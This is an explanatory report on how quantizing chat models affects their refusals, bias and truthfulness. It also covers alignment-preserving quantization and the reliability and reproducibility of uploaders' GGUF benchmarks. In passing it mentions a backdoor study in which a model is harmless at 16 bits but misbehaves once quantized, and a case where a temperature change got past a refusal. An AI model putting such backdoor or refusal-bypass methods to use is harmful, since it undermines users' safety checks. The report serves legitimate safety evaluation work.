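| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

No 4-bit method was best for both models. QUIK left Llama's result unchanged but worsened Mistral's by 8.4 points, while AWQ worsened Llama's by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 1.7. Bit width was a poor guide here too, since 2-bit AQLM did better than one of the 4-bit methods on each model.

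Safety and quality can fall together at 2 bits. Human raters classed 7.4% of the original Llama's answers as unsafe, compared with 7.8% for QUIK at 4 bits and 13.5% for QuIP# at 2 bits. The 2-bit version also gave garbled or repetitive answers to 6.3% of the questions, compared with 0.7% for the original, so a quality check might have caught the problem.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1.0. The 161 configurations produced about 322,000 responses, which a panel of six models judged.

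At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature was a greater risk than quantization. At a temperature of 1.0, Prasad and Pal's measure of how often a model's decisions changed reached 53.0% among the vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature together mostly had no larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Lower temperatures aren't always safer, though. In an example in *Q-resafe* (2025), lowering the temperature of Llama 2 7B Chat from its default of 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past a refusal. A study that collects only one answer per request, as Kadadekar's did, can't detect this instability.

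The results for 4-bit AWQ conflict. Kadadekar found fewer refusals in all five AWQ versions, Prasad and Pal found no increase in harmful answers for most models, and Kharinaev and colleagues found small losses. These studies used different models, software and scoring. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tries to separate the effect of quantization from that of other disturbances of similar size. It cites *Quantization Breaks the Format*, a paper on how compressing weights undermines the safety of the chat format in models that run on users' devices.

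### Truthfulness, bias and forgotten knowledge

Truthfulness seems to change little down to 3 bits. In Kurt's GGUF tests, the TruthfulQA score fell by less than one point even at Q3_K_S. Kharinaev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which truthfulness dropped significantly with GPTQ at 2 bits, while social biases stayed largely the same.

Chimeraforge found that bias worsened more with GPTQ at 4 bits. When scored by pattern matching, the share of answers without stereotypes fell by 18 to 21 points in three of the four smaller models and by 6 in the other. With AWQ, the change ranged from −6 to +2.5 points. Differences in software also complicate these comparisons, and the scoring is even less certain. Pattern matching rated 63.6% of answers from Phi-2's GPTQ version as free of stereotypes, but the judge rated only 22.7% that way.

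Quantization can also bring back information that developers had trained a model to forget. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which up to 83% of that information came back.

### Refusals lost through the cache

Storing the KV cache in fewer bits can reduce a model's refusals even when its weights are unchanged. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with 1,894 prompts on 11 chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion weights. With a low-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals although its perplexity rose by only 3%.

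The number format can matter as much as the bit width. An 8-bit floating-point cache in vLLM changed 30.3% of the decisions measured for Qwen2.5 7B, about 150 times as many as a simulated cache with evenly spaced 8-bit values. The bit width at which refusals began to collapse differed by four bits between model families. The safety of an 8-bit weight file therefore doesn't carry over to an 8-bit cache.

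### Quantizing without losing alignment

Ordinary quantization methods try to reproduce the original's outputs as closely as possible on average. Wee and colleagues argue that this neglects the few tokens on which safety training had most effect. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), uses two references: the chat model, which has had that training, and the base model from which the developer made it. Before rounding, CAQ adjusts the scaling and rotation of the weights and activations to minimize

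loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α · KL(base ‖ quantized)

The first term keeps the quantized model close to the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75 and calibrated on 128 samples of WikiText, so they needed no safety data. Processing Llama 2 7B took about 26 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, the method CAQ builds on.

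They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is much harsher than rounding only the weights, and measured safety by accuracy on SafetyBench.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| CAQ | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

The comparison with GPTQ exaggerates CAQ's benefit, because GPTQ ruined the models at this setting. It raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.2 to 60.8. OSTQuant is the fairer comparison, and CAQ improves on it by 2.6, 0.8 and 0.3 points.

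Even the largest of these gains doesn't establish that the model refuses harmful requests more often. In Kharinaev and colleagues' study, SafetyBench didn't distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from its abliterated version, so it can't show whether CAQ preserves refusals, but an open-ended test would.

*Q-resafe* repairs a model's safety behaviour after quantization, and Wee and colleagues say this takes additional curated data. *Q-realign* (2026) makes the repair during quantization, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* protects the weights that matter most for fairness and safety. Kadadekar cites *Q-realign* and CAQ but did not test either. None of these methods is part of the standard GGUF recipes, so someone who downloads a Q4_K_M file shouldn't assume that the uploader used one.

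### Refusals by bit width and by method

GGUF files at 8, 6 and 5 bits show no sign of a substantial loss of refusals. The judged refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in every model Kadadekar tested. At Q4_K_M the largest judged loss was 1.3 points, so a Q4_K_M file of a similar model will probably refuse about as often as its original. This evidence comes from one project, which tested only single requests in English on models with at most 7.6 billion weights.

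AWQ at 4 bits is harder to judge. The two studies that found smaller losses are better evidence of what is typical, because one checked its judge against people and the other tested more models. But a model with weak safety training can get considerably worse, as SmolLM3-3B did. For GPTQ at 4 bits, the main evidence is Kadadekar's, and the results are bad enough that anyone offering such a model to the public should test its refusals first, whatever its quality scores.

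At 3 bits, Q3_K_S lost at most 3.6 points by the judge's count. At 2 bits, several models refused noticeably less often, and some also produced garbled text, which a judge can mistake for refusal. A useful test of a 2-bit file therefore includes both harmless and harmful requests, and has a person read a sample of the answers.

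## Why safety audits of 4-bit models disagree

Kadadekar found that some low-bit models refused much less often than the original models, while Prasad and Pal found no general loss of safety at 4 bits. Ferrara reported that compressed models still refused harmful requests and did not start refusing harmless ones.

Different test methods can't fully explain the disagreement, because a single study can find changes in both directions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refused 250 harmless questions. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But between 16 and 4 bits, it rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from the same family. No change at 8 bits was significant.

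### Three possible explanations

Audits may disagree because whether a model refuses a given prompt can be unstable. A tiny change in the weights can alter an early word of a reply, which may then turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. If this happens often and at random, small audits will find gains and losses in safety that are due to chance.

Alternatively, any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might have the same effect on a given model, but that effect might differ between models. Almost any damage might make one model refuse less and another refuse more. Audits would then disagree because they tested different models.

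The direction may also depend on the particular rounding error. Two recipes with the same number of bits round the weights differently, so even audits of the same model could disagree if they used different files. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can construct a model that is harmless at 16 bits but misbehaves once quantized.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya quantized the three chat models with mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. mlx-lm's default 4-bit format uses groups of 64 weights and takes up 4.5 bits per weight.

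One test used 562 harmful requests, each with the beginning of a compliant reply, and checked whether the model continued into harmful content. The other used 400 adversarial prompts, written to stop a model from refusing, and let the model begin its own reply. Every version received the same prompts, so Kaya could use paired statistical tests. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled the replies, and Kaya also labelled 800 of them by hand without knowing which version had written them.

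Kaya set the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. The plan was in a private repository rather than a public registry, so outsiders have to ask to see its history.

### Label changes at 8 bits

An 8-bit version makes nearly the same predictions as the original, so it shows how many labels change when quantization has almost no effect. Kaya first ran the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B twice on 100 of the begun replies and got identical text, so the software added no randomness. The table compares the quantized versions with the originals on all 562 begun replies, using the judge's labels.

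| Model | Identical replies, 8 bits | Labels changed, 8 bits | Change in harmful rate, 8 bits | Labels changed, 4 bits | Change in harmful rate, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

At 8 bits, most replies differed somewhere from the original model's, and 3% to 10% of the labels changed between harmful and harmless. About as many replies became harmful as became harmless, and none of the changes in the overall rate of harmful replies was significant.

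A count of changed labels can be misleading. With the 4-bit Llama, the label changed for 104 prompts, 52 in each direction, so the harmful rate stayed the same. Random sampling alone changes about as many labels. Two sampled runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit version disagreed on 19.4%.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) measures the share of prompts on which a model switches between refusing and complying, and treats it as a sign of weakened security. Kaya's 8-bit results suggest that this share can be substantial even when the model is no less safe overall.

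Decisions that a model makes in one step, without writing a reply, seem more stable. *Chinese Decision* (2026) covers a family of models built for such decisions. Their Q8_0 files gave a different answer from the original models about 1% of the time. In a smaller check on the largest model, running the 16-bit version in different software changed about as many answers as quantizing to 8 bits. Small differences have more chances to grow in a written reply, which may be why Kaya's labels changed more often.

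Unstable labels can therefore explain disagreements between small audits, but they don't easily explain the 4-bit result for Qwen2.5-3B. In that comparison, 68 prompts produced harmful content only from the 4-bit version and 33 only from the original. Even after correction for multiple tests, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 tests.

### Opposite changes in two models

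According to the judge, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of the begun replies at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, an increase of 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 19.4 points under Kaya's own labels (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4) and 11.0 points under Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

The human estimate of 19.4 points is much less precise than it looks, though the direction of the change is much more certain. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge had given the two versions different labels. In 34 of them only the 4-bit reply was harmful, and in nine only the original's was. That difference accounts for 4.4 points. The other 15 come from a sample of 50 pairs on which the judge had given both versions the same label. In the larger group, where the judge had called both replies harmless, each labelled pair stands for about 16 prompts,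 so a net difference of five or six pairs would be enough to produce most of the 15 points.

Cutting replies short also contributed to the gap. Kaya stopped every reply after 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen's replies reached that limit. Many broke off just as they began to comply. Kaya usually counted these as harmful, but the judge tended to do so only when the reply included the harmful content itself. Tripling the limit on 150 prompts didn't remove the effect, which was 4.0 points with the short limit and 6.0 with the longer one.

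Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction on the adversarial prompts. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit version with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. Kaya first saw the drop on a separate set of 200 prompts, then confirmed it on the 400 held-out ones. The 8-bit version showed no significant change.

The 4-bit Llama was not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It also refused 15.2% of harmless prompts written in the same adversarial style, up from 9.5%, while its refusals of plain harmless questions hardly changed. That increase comes from an exploratory comparison without correction for multiple tests, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

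Neither model changed significantly in the other main test. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance with adversarial prompts fell by 2.3 points, well within the margin of error, and Llama's compliance rate on begun replies did not change. Two audits of the same file could therefore disagree simply because they used different kinds of prompt.

Kaya reports no significant shift for Qwen3-4B in either main test, but some secondary results suggest that the model became more compliant. Compliance with the held-out adversarial prompts rose by 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction. Compliance with another set of harmful requests also rose by 3.8 points (confidence interval 1.8 to 6.0), and refusals of harmless adversarial-style prompts fell from 21.0% to 12.4%. Compliance rose by 10.0 points on the first 200 adversarial prompts, so an audit that stopped there would have reported a much larger effect.

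### Shuffling, reversing and rescaling the error

Kaya made versions of each model with artificial errors to test whether the size or the pattern of the rounding errors caused the two shifts. The block of weights 0.12, −0.30, 0.07 and 0.70 illustrates the method. Rounding it to 4 bits, with a step of 0.10, produces the errors in the first row.

| Version | Errors | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
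| Real rounding | −0.02, 0, +0.03, 0 | 0.10, −0.30, 0.10, 0.70 |
| Reversed | +0.02, 0, −0.03, 0 | 0.14, −0.30, 0.04, 0.70 |
| Shuffled | 0, +0.03, 0, −0.02 | 0.12, −0.27, 0.07, 0.68 |
| Random | +0.01, −0.02, +0.02, −0.02 | 0.13, −0.32, 0.09, 0.68 |
| Half-size | −0.01, 0, +0.015, 0 | 0.11, −0.30, 0.085, 0.70 |

The real, reversed, shuffled and random errors all have the same overall size, since the squares in each set add up to 0.0013. Kaya did the same for every matrix that the 4-bit format rounds, matching the size row by row, and stored the results at 16 bits.

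If only the size of the error matters, the reversed, shuffled and random errors should all move a model in the same direction as the real error does. If the particular error matters, reversing it should reverse the change, and the effects of the shuffled and random errors should average about zero. Doubling or halving the real error should then double or halve the change.

The table shows each version's change from the original, in points. Kaya ran these controls mainly in the two cases where quantization had produced a shift.

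| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half-size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
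| Double-size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Adding the real rounding error to the 16-bit weights reproduced both shifts, which confirms that the method works. The six shuffled and random versions of the error produced shifts that averaged close to zero in both models. The reversed errors shifted the models in the opposite direction, though neither result was significant by itself. Larger errors had larger effects. Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error.

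The evidence is clearer for Qwen than for Llama. Averaging the real and reversed results gives the part of a shift that stays the same when the error changes sign. For Llama, that part is −3.3 points, about a third of the total. All three shuffled versions also made Llama less compliant, by 4.8 points on average, while the random ones made it 2.5 points more compliant. This may be because shuffling within a group preserves the group's total error and random noise does not, but Kaya didn't test that explanation.

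Two of the control errors, one shuffled and one random, also changed Llama's compliance by more than 6 points, in opposite directions. Both changes were significant before correction. Kaya also chose the two cases tested because the real error had a large effect in them, so we would expect its effect to exceed the control average. Even if the real error were no different in kind from the six controls, it would have the largest effect one time in seven.

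The reversed and rescaled versions are therefore better evidence than the comparison with the average. Together they show that the pattern of the error affects the direction of the shift. They do not show that rounding is worse for refusals than other disturbances of the same size. Kaya cites a 2026 workshop paper that bears on this second claim. In it, Razan and Shivam found that real 4-bit rounding changed more decisions than a random-noise model predicted.

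### Recipes with the same number of bits

If the particular error matters, quantization recipes of similar size should have different effects. Kaya tested several in the same two cases. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format. The changes for Q4_K_M are relative to the 16-bit model running in llama.cpp.

| Recipe | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
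| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | conversion failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M didn't significantly change the rate of harmful continuations in either model. Its extra half bit per weight doesn't explain this for Qwen, because an mlx-lm version with groups of 32 weights also had 5.00 bits per weight and still raised the rate by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M changed 15.8% of individual labels for Qwen and 11.5% for Llama, but the changes mostly cancelled out.

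The result agrees with Kadadekar's finding that no Q4_K_M file changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points. It doesn't rule out small shifts, because the 95% interval runs from −4.4 to +2.1 for Qwen and from −0.8 to +6.0 for Llama. Kaya also made the files without an importance matrix. Using one changes the rounding errors, so popular uploads made with one may behave differently.

The models' internal activity was not a reliable warning either. Kaya measured how far each version's activations moved along the refusal direction. Activations in the 4-bit versions moved the expected way, toward less refusal in Qwen and more in Llama. But in some versions of Qwen they moved nearly as far without the model becoming more compliant.

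### Refusal can change while likelihood barely moves

Kaya's test of Llama with half the real quantization error gives the clearest reason not to rely on perplexity as a safety check. Kaya measured how well each version predicted the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. With half the error, Llama's average negative log-probability rose by only 0.005 per token, equivalent to a 0.5% rise in perplexity, but its compliance rate on adversarial prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

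Halving the error cut the loss of likelihood to about an eighth, but the change in compliance fell only to a little more than half. This is probably because the original model predicts its own replies about as well as any slightly altered version could. For small errors in either direction, the loss of likelihood therefore grows roughly with the square of the error. The refusal rate is not at such an optimum, so it can rise or fall in direct proportion to the error.

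The drop in likelihood also poorly predicted which format would change a model's behavior. MXFP4 lowered likelihood the most in all three models but left Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations almost unchanged. Kaya ran no task benchmark, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary test scores would have predicted the changes better.

Refusals lost through a low-bit KV cache fit the same pattern. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes these losses to overlap between the activation channels that carry refusal and the unusually large channels that a quantizer has to accommodate. If so, the location of an error matters as well as its size.

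Kaya ran all the experiments on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, which limited their scale. They cover three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, almost always with one short reply per prompt and no random sampling. Six shuffled and random versions per case give only a rough idea of what such errors usually do. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled only the begun replies, so the Llama result depends on automatic judges. The main judge was itself a 4-bit model, and *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found that quantized models used to score answers tend to reverse close decisions. Because the same judge labelled both versions, this probably added noise more than it favoured one side.

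### Shrinking decision margins

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) offer another account in *Which decisions low-bit quantization breaks, and how to predict them*. They studied 16 language models and concluded, in Kaya's summary, that quantization shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise. A margin is the lead that a model's preferred choice, such as refusing, has over the alternative. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula for the margin m′ after quantization:

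m′ ≈ c · m + b

Here m is the original margin, c is usually less than one, and b is a constant. Suppose c is 0.8 and b is −0.5. A decision with a margin of 2 keeps a margin of 1.1, but one with a margin of 0.5 ends at −0.1, so the model switches to the other choice. If b were zero, the margins would shrink to 1.6 and 0.4, and neither decision would change. Shrinkage alone can't reverse a decision, but it makes the other choice more likely when a program samples the model's replies at random.

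There is good evidence that quantization mainly changes close decisions. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 90% of the changed answers at Q4_K_M and all of them at Q8_0.

The evidence that margins shrink is less consistent. *HiFA4* (2026) found narrower margins after rounding a model's attention calculations to 4 bits, even on questions the model still answered correctly. But *Sirius-Tiamat* tested the formula on an encoder, a model that reads a text and outputs a decision, and found c close to one at every bit width. Margins fell by a roughly constant amount at each width, 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3, with increasing scatter. *The Vulnerability Window* found that random noise with no preferred direction could explain most changed decisions, and *QuantiBias*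 (2026), a benchmark of bias in quantized models, also treats rounding as noise of this kind.

Wu and colleagues' account is partly compatible with Kaya's. Margins help to explain which decisions are likely to change, while Kaya's controls concern whether those changes produce more or fewer refusals overall. If quantization narrowed every margin in the same way, the net effect would depend on whether a model's close decisions were mostly refusals or mostly compliant replies. Reversing the quantization error without changing its size should then shift the model in the same direction. That could explain the third of Llama's shift that did not change sign.

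It can't account for the larger part, which reversed when the rounding error was reversed. For the formula to fit that part, b would have to differ between refusing and complying and depend on the particular rounding error. Kaya did not measure margins, but measuring them in the reversed versions would test this directly.

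## What uploaders report, and how little has been checked independently

Most users can't compare a quantized file with its original, so they rely on what the uploader reports. Unsloth's benchmarks of the Qwen3.5 models, from February and March 2026, are unusually detailed, which makes them a good case for examining how far to trust such figures.

### Unsloth's comparison of 29 files

Unsloth concentrated on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, and ran more than 150 divergence tests. Its results table lists 29 files: 14 from Unsloth itself, eight from bartowski, four from AesSedai, two from noctrex and one from ubergarm. The table gives each file's size, perplexity, mean divergence and 99.9th percentile of divergence, which only one token in a thousand exceeds. Unsloth claims, mainly on the basis of that percentile, that its files are the best available at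 nearly every bit width. The table below shows some of the results.

| Uploader | File | Size (GB) | Perplexity | Mean divergence | Divergence, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bartowski | Q2_K_L | 11.98 | 7.550 | 0.156 | 3.81 |
| Unsloth | Q2_K_XL | 12.04 | 7.044 | 0.097 | 2.91 |
| Unsloth | Q4_K_M | 18.49 | 6.605 | 0.0192 | 0.55 |
| Unsloth | Q4_K_XL | 19.17 | 6.592 | 0.0137 | 0.41 |
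| bartowski | Q4_K_M | 19.77 | 6.610 | 0.0182 | 0.58 |
| AesSedai | Q4_K_M | 20.62 | 6.567 | 0.0096 | 0.32 |
| AesSedai | Q5_K_M | 24.45 | 6.536 | 0.0058 | 0.21 |
| Unsloth | Q6_K_S | 26.56 | 6.546 | 0.0065 | 0.22 |
| Unsloth | Q8_K_XL | 36.04 | 6.535 | 0.0026 | 0.10 |

These results only partly support the claim. Twelve of Unsloth's 14 files are on the Pareto frontier of size and divergence, but so are all four of AesSedai's files and three of bartowski's eight. AesSedai's Q5_K_M is smaller than Unsloth's Q6_K_S and closer to the original. The table has only Unsloth's files above 25 GB, so Unsloth's largest files are not compared with other uploaders' files of similar size.

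Neither of the two Q4_K_M files is clearly better. Unsloth's has the lower 99.9th percentile and is 1.3 GB smaller, while bartowski's has the lower mean. One user on Hacker News, a technology forum, looked at rows like these and saw no meaningful difference between the two uploaders.

Unsloth published the table even though some rivals did well in it, and it released the divergence results for 121 experimental configurations. The experimental files and other data take up more than 9 TB. The experiments varied the bit width of each type of tensor to find out which parts of the model tolerate rounding. Most tensors in the expert layers tolerated about 3 bits. The attention tensors and the state-space layers' output tensors were much more sensitive, and rounding the latter saved almost no space. Other uploaders can use these findings in their own mixes. Because Unsloth's files are so popular,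 Marie calls its plan to publish such figures more systematically a huge advance.

### Two replacements in nine days

One Hacker News user said that Unsloth uploaded its first files for this model on 24 February and different ones on 27 February. Users had noticed that the original Q4_K_XL, which one of them called the most popular file for the model, did worse than others of similar size. Unsloth's model card says that the February update removed layers in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, from three recipes.

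Some users called the first Q4_K_XL broken and complained that Unsloth had not explained the change. An Unsloth developer denied this, writing that only the old Q4_K_XL was affected and that its perplexity was only slightly higher. Unsloth's benchmark page partly supports the users, reporting that MXFP4 is much worse than Q4_K on several attention and state-space tensors while saving only a quarter of a bit per weight. But nobody in the discussion reported testing the old file on tasks, so the evidence doesn't establish that it was broken.

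Unsloth also fixed a fault in the chat template that affected tool calling. It says the fault was present in every uploader's files. A divergence test on plain text would not have found it.

The 5 March replacement brought new calibration data as well as the improved quantization method. A pinned notice on Hugging Face labels it the "Final" update. For the 35-billion-weight model, the main aim was to lower the maximum divergence, the largest value at any single token.

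| File | Old size (GB) | New size (GB) | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 12.0 | 11.3 | 8.24 | 8.16 |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 16.1 | 15.5 | 5.51 | 5.15 |
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 19.2 | 20.7 | 5.89 | 2.88 |
| UD-Q5_K_XL | 23.2 | 24.6 | 5.54 | 3.21 |

The maximum fell sharply only for the 4-bit and 5-bit files, which also grew by 6% to 8%, so the extra bits may explain part of the improvement. The 2-bit and 3-bit files became smaller, and their maximums fell by 1% and 7%. Because the maximum depends on a single token, it is a poor measure of how the file performs on the rest of the text.

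The second replacement also made the main results table out of date, because the sizes it gives for these four files match the versions Unsloth replaced. The new Q4_K_XL is about as large as AesSedai's Q4_K_M, but the page's tables give only the maximum divergence for the new file, so they don't show which of the two is closer to the original on average.

Replacing files also makes independent tests out of date. Marie tested Unsloth's smaller Qwen3.5 models after the company had removed MXFP4, but more updates followed, and bartowski has also replaced files Marie tested. On Hugging Face, users asked for the return of TQ1_0, the 94 GB file that had done surprisingly well in The Kaitchup's tests. A file name is therefore not enough to identify which version someone tested. The repository's history is more useful, and one Hacker News user used it to link to the 24 February version.

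### Why an uploader's own figures are weak evidence

An uploader who publishes a benchmark makes most of the decisions that affect the result. The table separates the weaknesses that Unsloth's page documents from those that are only possible.

| Weakness | In Unsloth's Qwen3.5 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The uploader chooses the rivals | Documented: 14 of the 29 files are Unsloth's, and none are from lmstudio-community or mradermacher |
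| The uploader chooses the measure | Documented, but the mean and the 99.9th percentile put the same files on the frontier |
| The uploader tunes files to the measure | Documented: Unsloth compared tensor mixes by the 99.9th percentile and later reduced the maximum directly |
| The uploader replaces files after testing | Documented, for at least four files in the table |
| The uploader chooses a favourable text | Possible, but Unsloth apparently used the usual WikiText test |
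| The uploader calibrates on similar text | Possible, but Unsloth says its calibration text is different |

Unsloth's choice of rivals probably affected the results somewhat. bartowski published 23 quantized types of the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, so the eight bartowski files in Unsloth's table are probably a selection. An uploader who enters many files at closely spaced sizes also has more chances to reach the frontier. But Unsloth included AesSedai's files, which were strong competitors, and it probably wouldn't have done so if it had wanted an easy comparison.

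The choice of measure mattered less. Ranking the files by mean divergence instead of the 99.9th percentile leaves the same 19 files on the frontier. Ranking them by perplexity leaves 18, ten of them from Unsloth. Q4_K_XL drops out and ubergarm's Q4_0 joins.

Tuning is harder to assess. If an uploader tries 121 configurations and picks a mix that does well on one text, the same text will probably exaggerate how good the mix is. The main concern is that the mix could suit that kind of text better than the conversations and programs people use the model for. Random error matters less, since divergence is precise even on a short text. localbench's results for another model, Gemma 4 31B, suggest that overfitting isn't a serious problem for Unsloth, because nearly all of its UD files reached the frontier on text that Unsloth had not chosen.

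Unsloth argues that calibration puts its files at a disadvantage, because most uploaders calibrate on text that resembles the WikiText test, in the same 512-token windows, while Unsloth uses long conversations and tool calls. If so, the table understates the quality of Unsloth's files relative to the others. That explanation favours the company, and settling the question would require a test on text that none of the uploaders used for calibration.

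Unsloth warns that perplexity and divergence can mislead. Its example is Marie's test of MiniMax M2.5, in which Unsloth's IQ2_XXS did better on programming and general knowledge than AesSedai's IQ3_S, despite being 11 GB smaller. AesSedai had measured better perplexity and divergence for the 3-bit file. Unsloth's page lists the perplexities as 0.36 and 0.24 and the divergences as 9.0 and 8.3, but the labels are evidently swapped, because perplexity can't be below 1.

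The same warning applies to Unsloth's results for Qwen3.5. If lower divergence doesn't necessarily mean better answers, Unsloth's lead on divergence doesn't show that its files produce better answers. A Hacker News user made a similar objection, pointing out that Unsloth had played down these measures while changing its files to score better on them. Unsloth can do both without contradiction if divergence is only a rough guide, as Unsloth says, but a rough guide can't support a claim to be the best by a small margin.

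### Rebuilding a published file

A more basic question is whether the uploader made the file from the developer's weights in the way the model card describes. If the uploader discloses enough, someone else can repeat the conversion and check that the two files are bit-for-bit identical.

Liu and Tsai searched 198 popular GGUF repositories for the information needed to rebuild their files: the 16-bit weights, the importance matrix if the uploader used one, the quantizer's version, and how the uploader compiled the quantizer. None recorded everything. GGUF has no standard field for the quantizer's version or its compiler settings. Nineteen model cards listed the llama.cpp version, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates. The weights and any importance matrix were available for up to 148 repositories.

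The result of zero out of 198 measures what uploaders disclose, not whether anyone could rebuild the files. Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of the eight files in their trial. At least three of those seven were also in the survey, so someone willing to guess the settings could rebuild at least three of the 198.

One missing detail is how the processor does its arithmetic. While searching for the best scale for a block, the quantizer repeatedly calculates expressions such as a × b + c. Some processors do this in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results differ only in the last digits, but when two scales are almost equally good, this can change which one the quantizer picks and therefore which codes it stores. Liu and Tsai compared files of four quantization types made on an Apple computer and a Linux PC. With default settings,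 only Q8_0, which needs no scale search, came out the same on both. When they turned off the one-step calculation, all four types matched.

Reproducing a quantized file can also require the exact type of each tensor, not just the recipe name. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of bartowski's 23 quantized files of Qwen3.5-0.8B from the recipe names alone, but all 23 matched when they copied each tensor's type from the published files. For an IBM Granite model with about 3 billion weights, the Q4_K_M recipe reproduced 263 of 363 tensors, and the exact types reproduced them all.

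An uploader also has to publish the importance matrix, because the calibration text isn't enough to rebuild a file exactly. Liu and Tsai recomputed the matrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B from the same text, and all 186 entries came out slightly different, typically by about 0.006%. These differences changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Older files can be even harder to rebuild. The only one of the eight files that they could not rebuild was a Q4_K_M made with an older release of llama.cpp. That release's output also depended on the instruction set of the uploader's processor, and none of their six configurations reproduced the file.

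These trials probably overstate how easy rebuilding is in general, because Liu and Tsai chose repositories that disclosed more than most, all of them from bartowski. Uploaders could make rebuilding easier by recording a few more settings. A proposed change to llama.cpp would turn off the one-step calculation by default, but the maintainers had not adopted it by September 2026.

### What a signature proves

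Some AI companies now digitally sign models, as software publishers do with their files. If a developer signs the 16-bit weights, users can check that those weights came from the developer and that nobody has altered them. The signature doesn't cover a quantized file that someone else makes later.

The uploader could sign the quantized file instead, so that users could confirm who published it and that it has not changed since. But an uploader could also sign a tampered file, so someone would still have to rebuild it to show that it came from the developer's weights by the stated recipe.

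Liu and Tsai therefore propose that uploaders sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, including the weights, tensor types, importance matrix and compiler settings. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish the results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't need to. Liu and Tsai also tested whether a statistical comparison could detect tampering when an exact match isn't possible. It detected widespread random changes but missed a small targeted one, so they recommend relying on exact matches.

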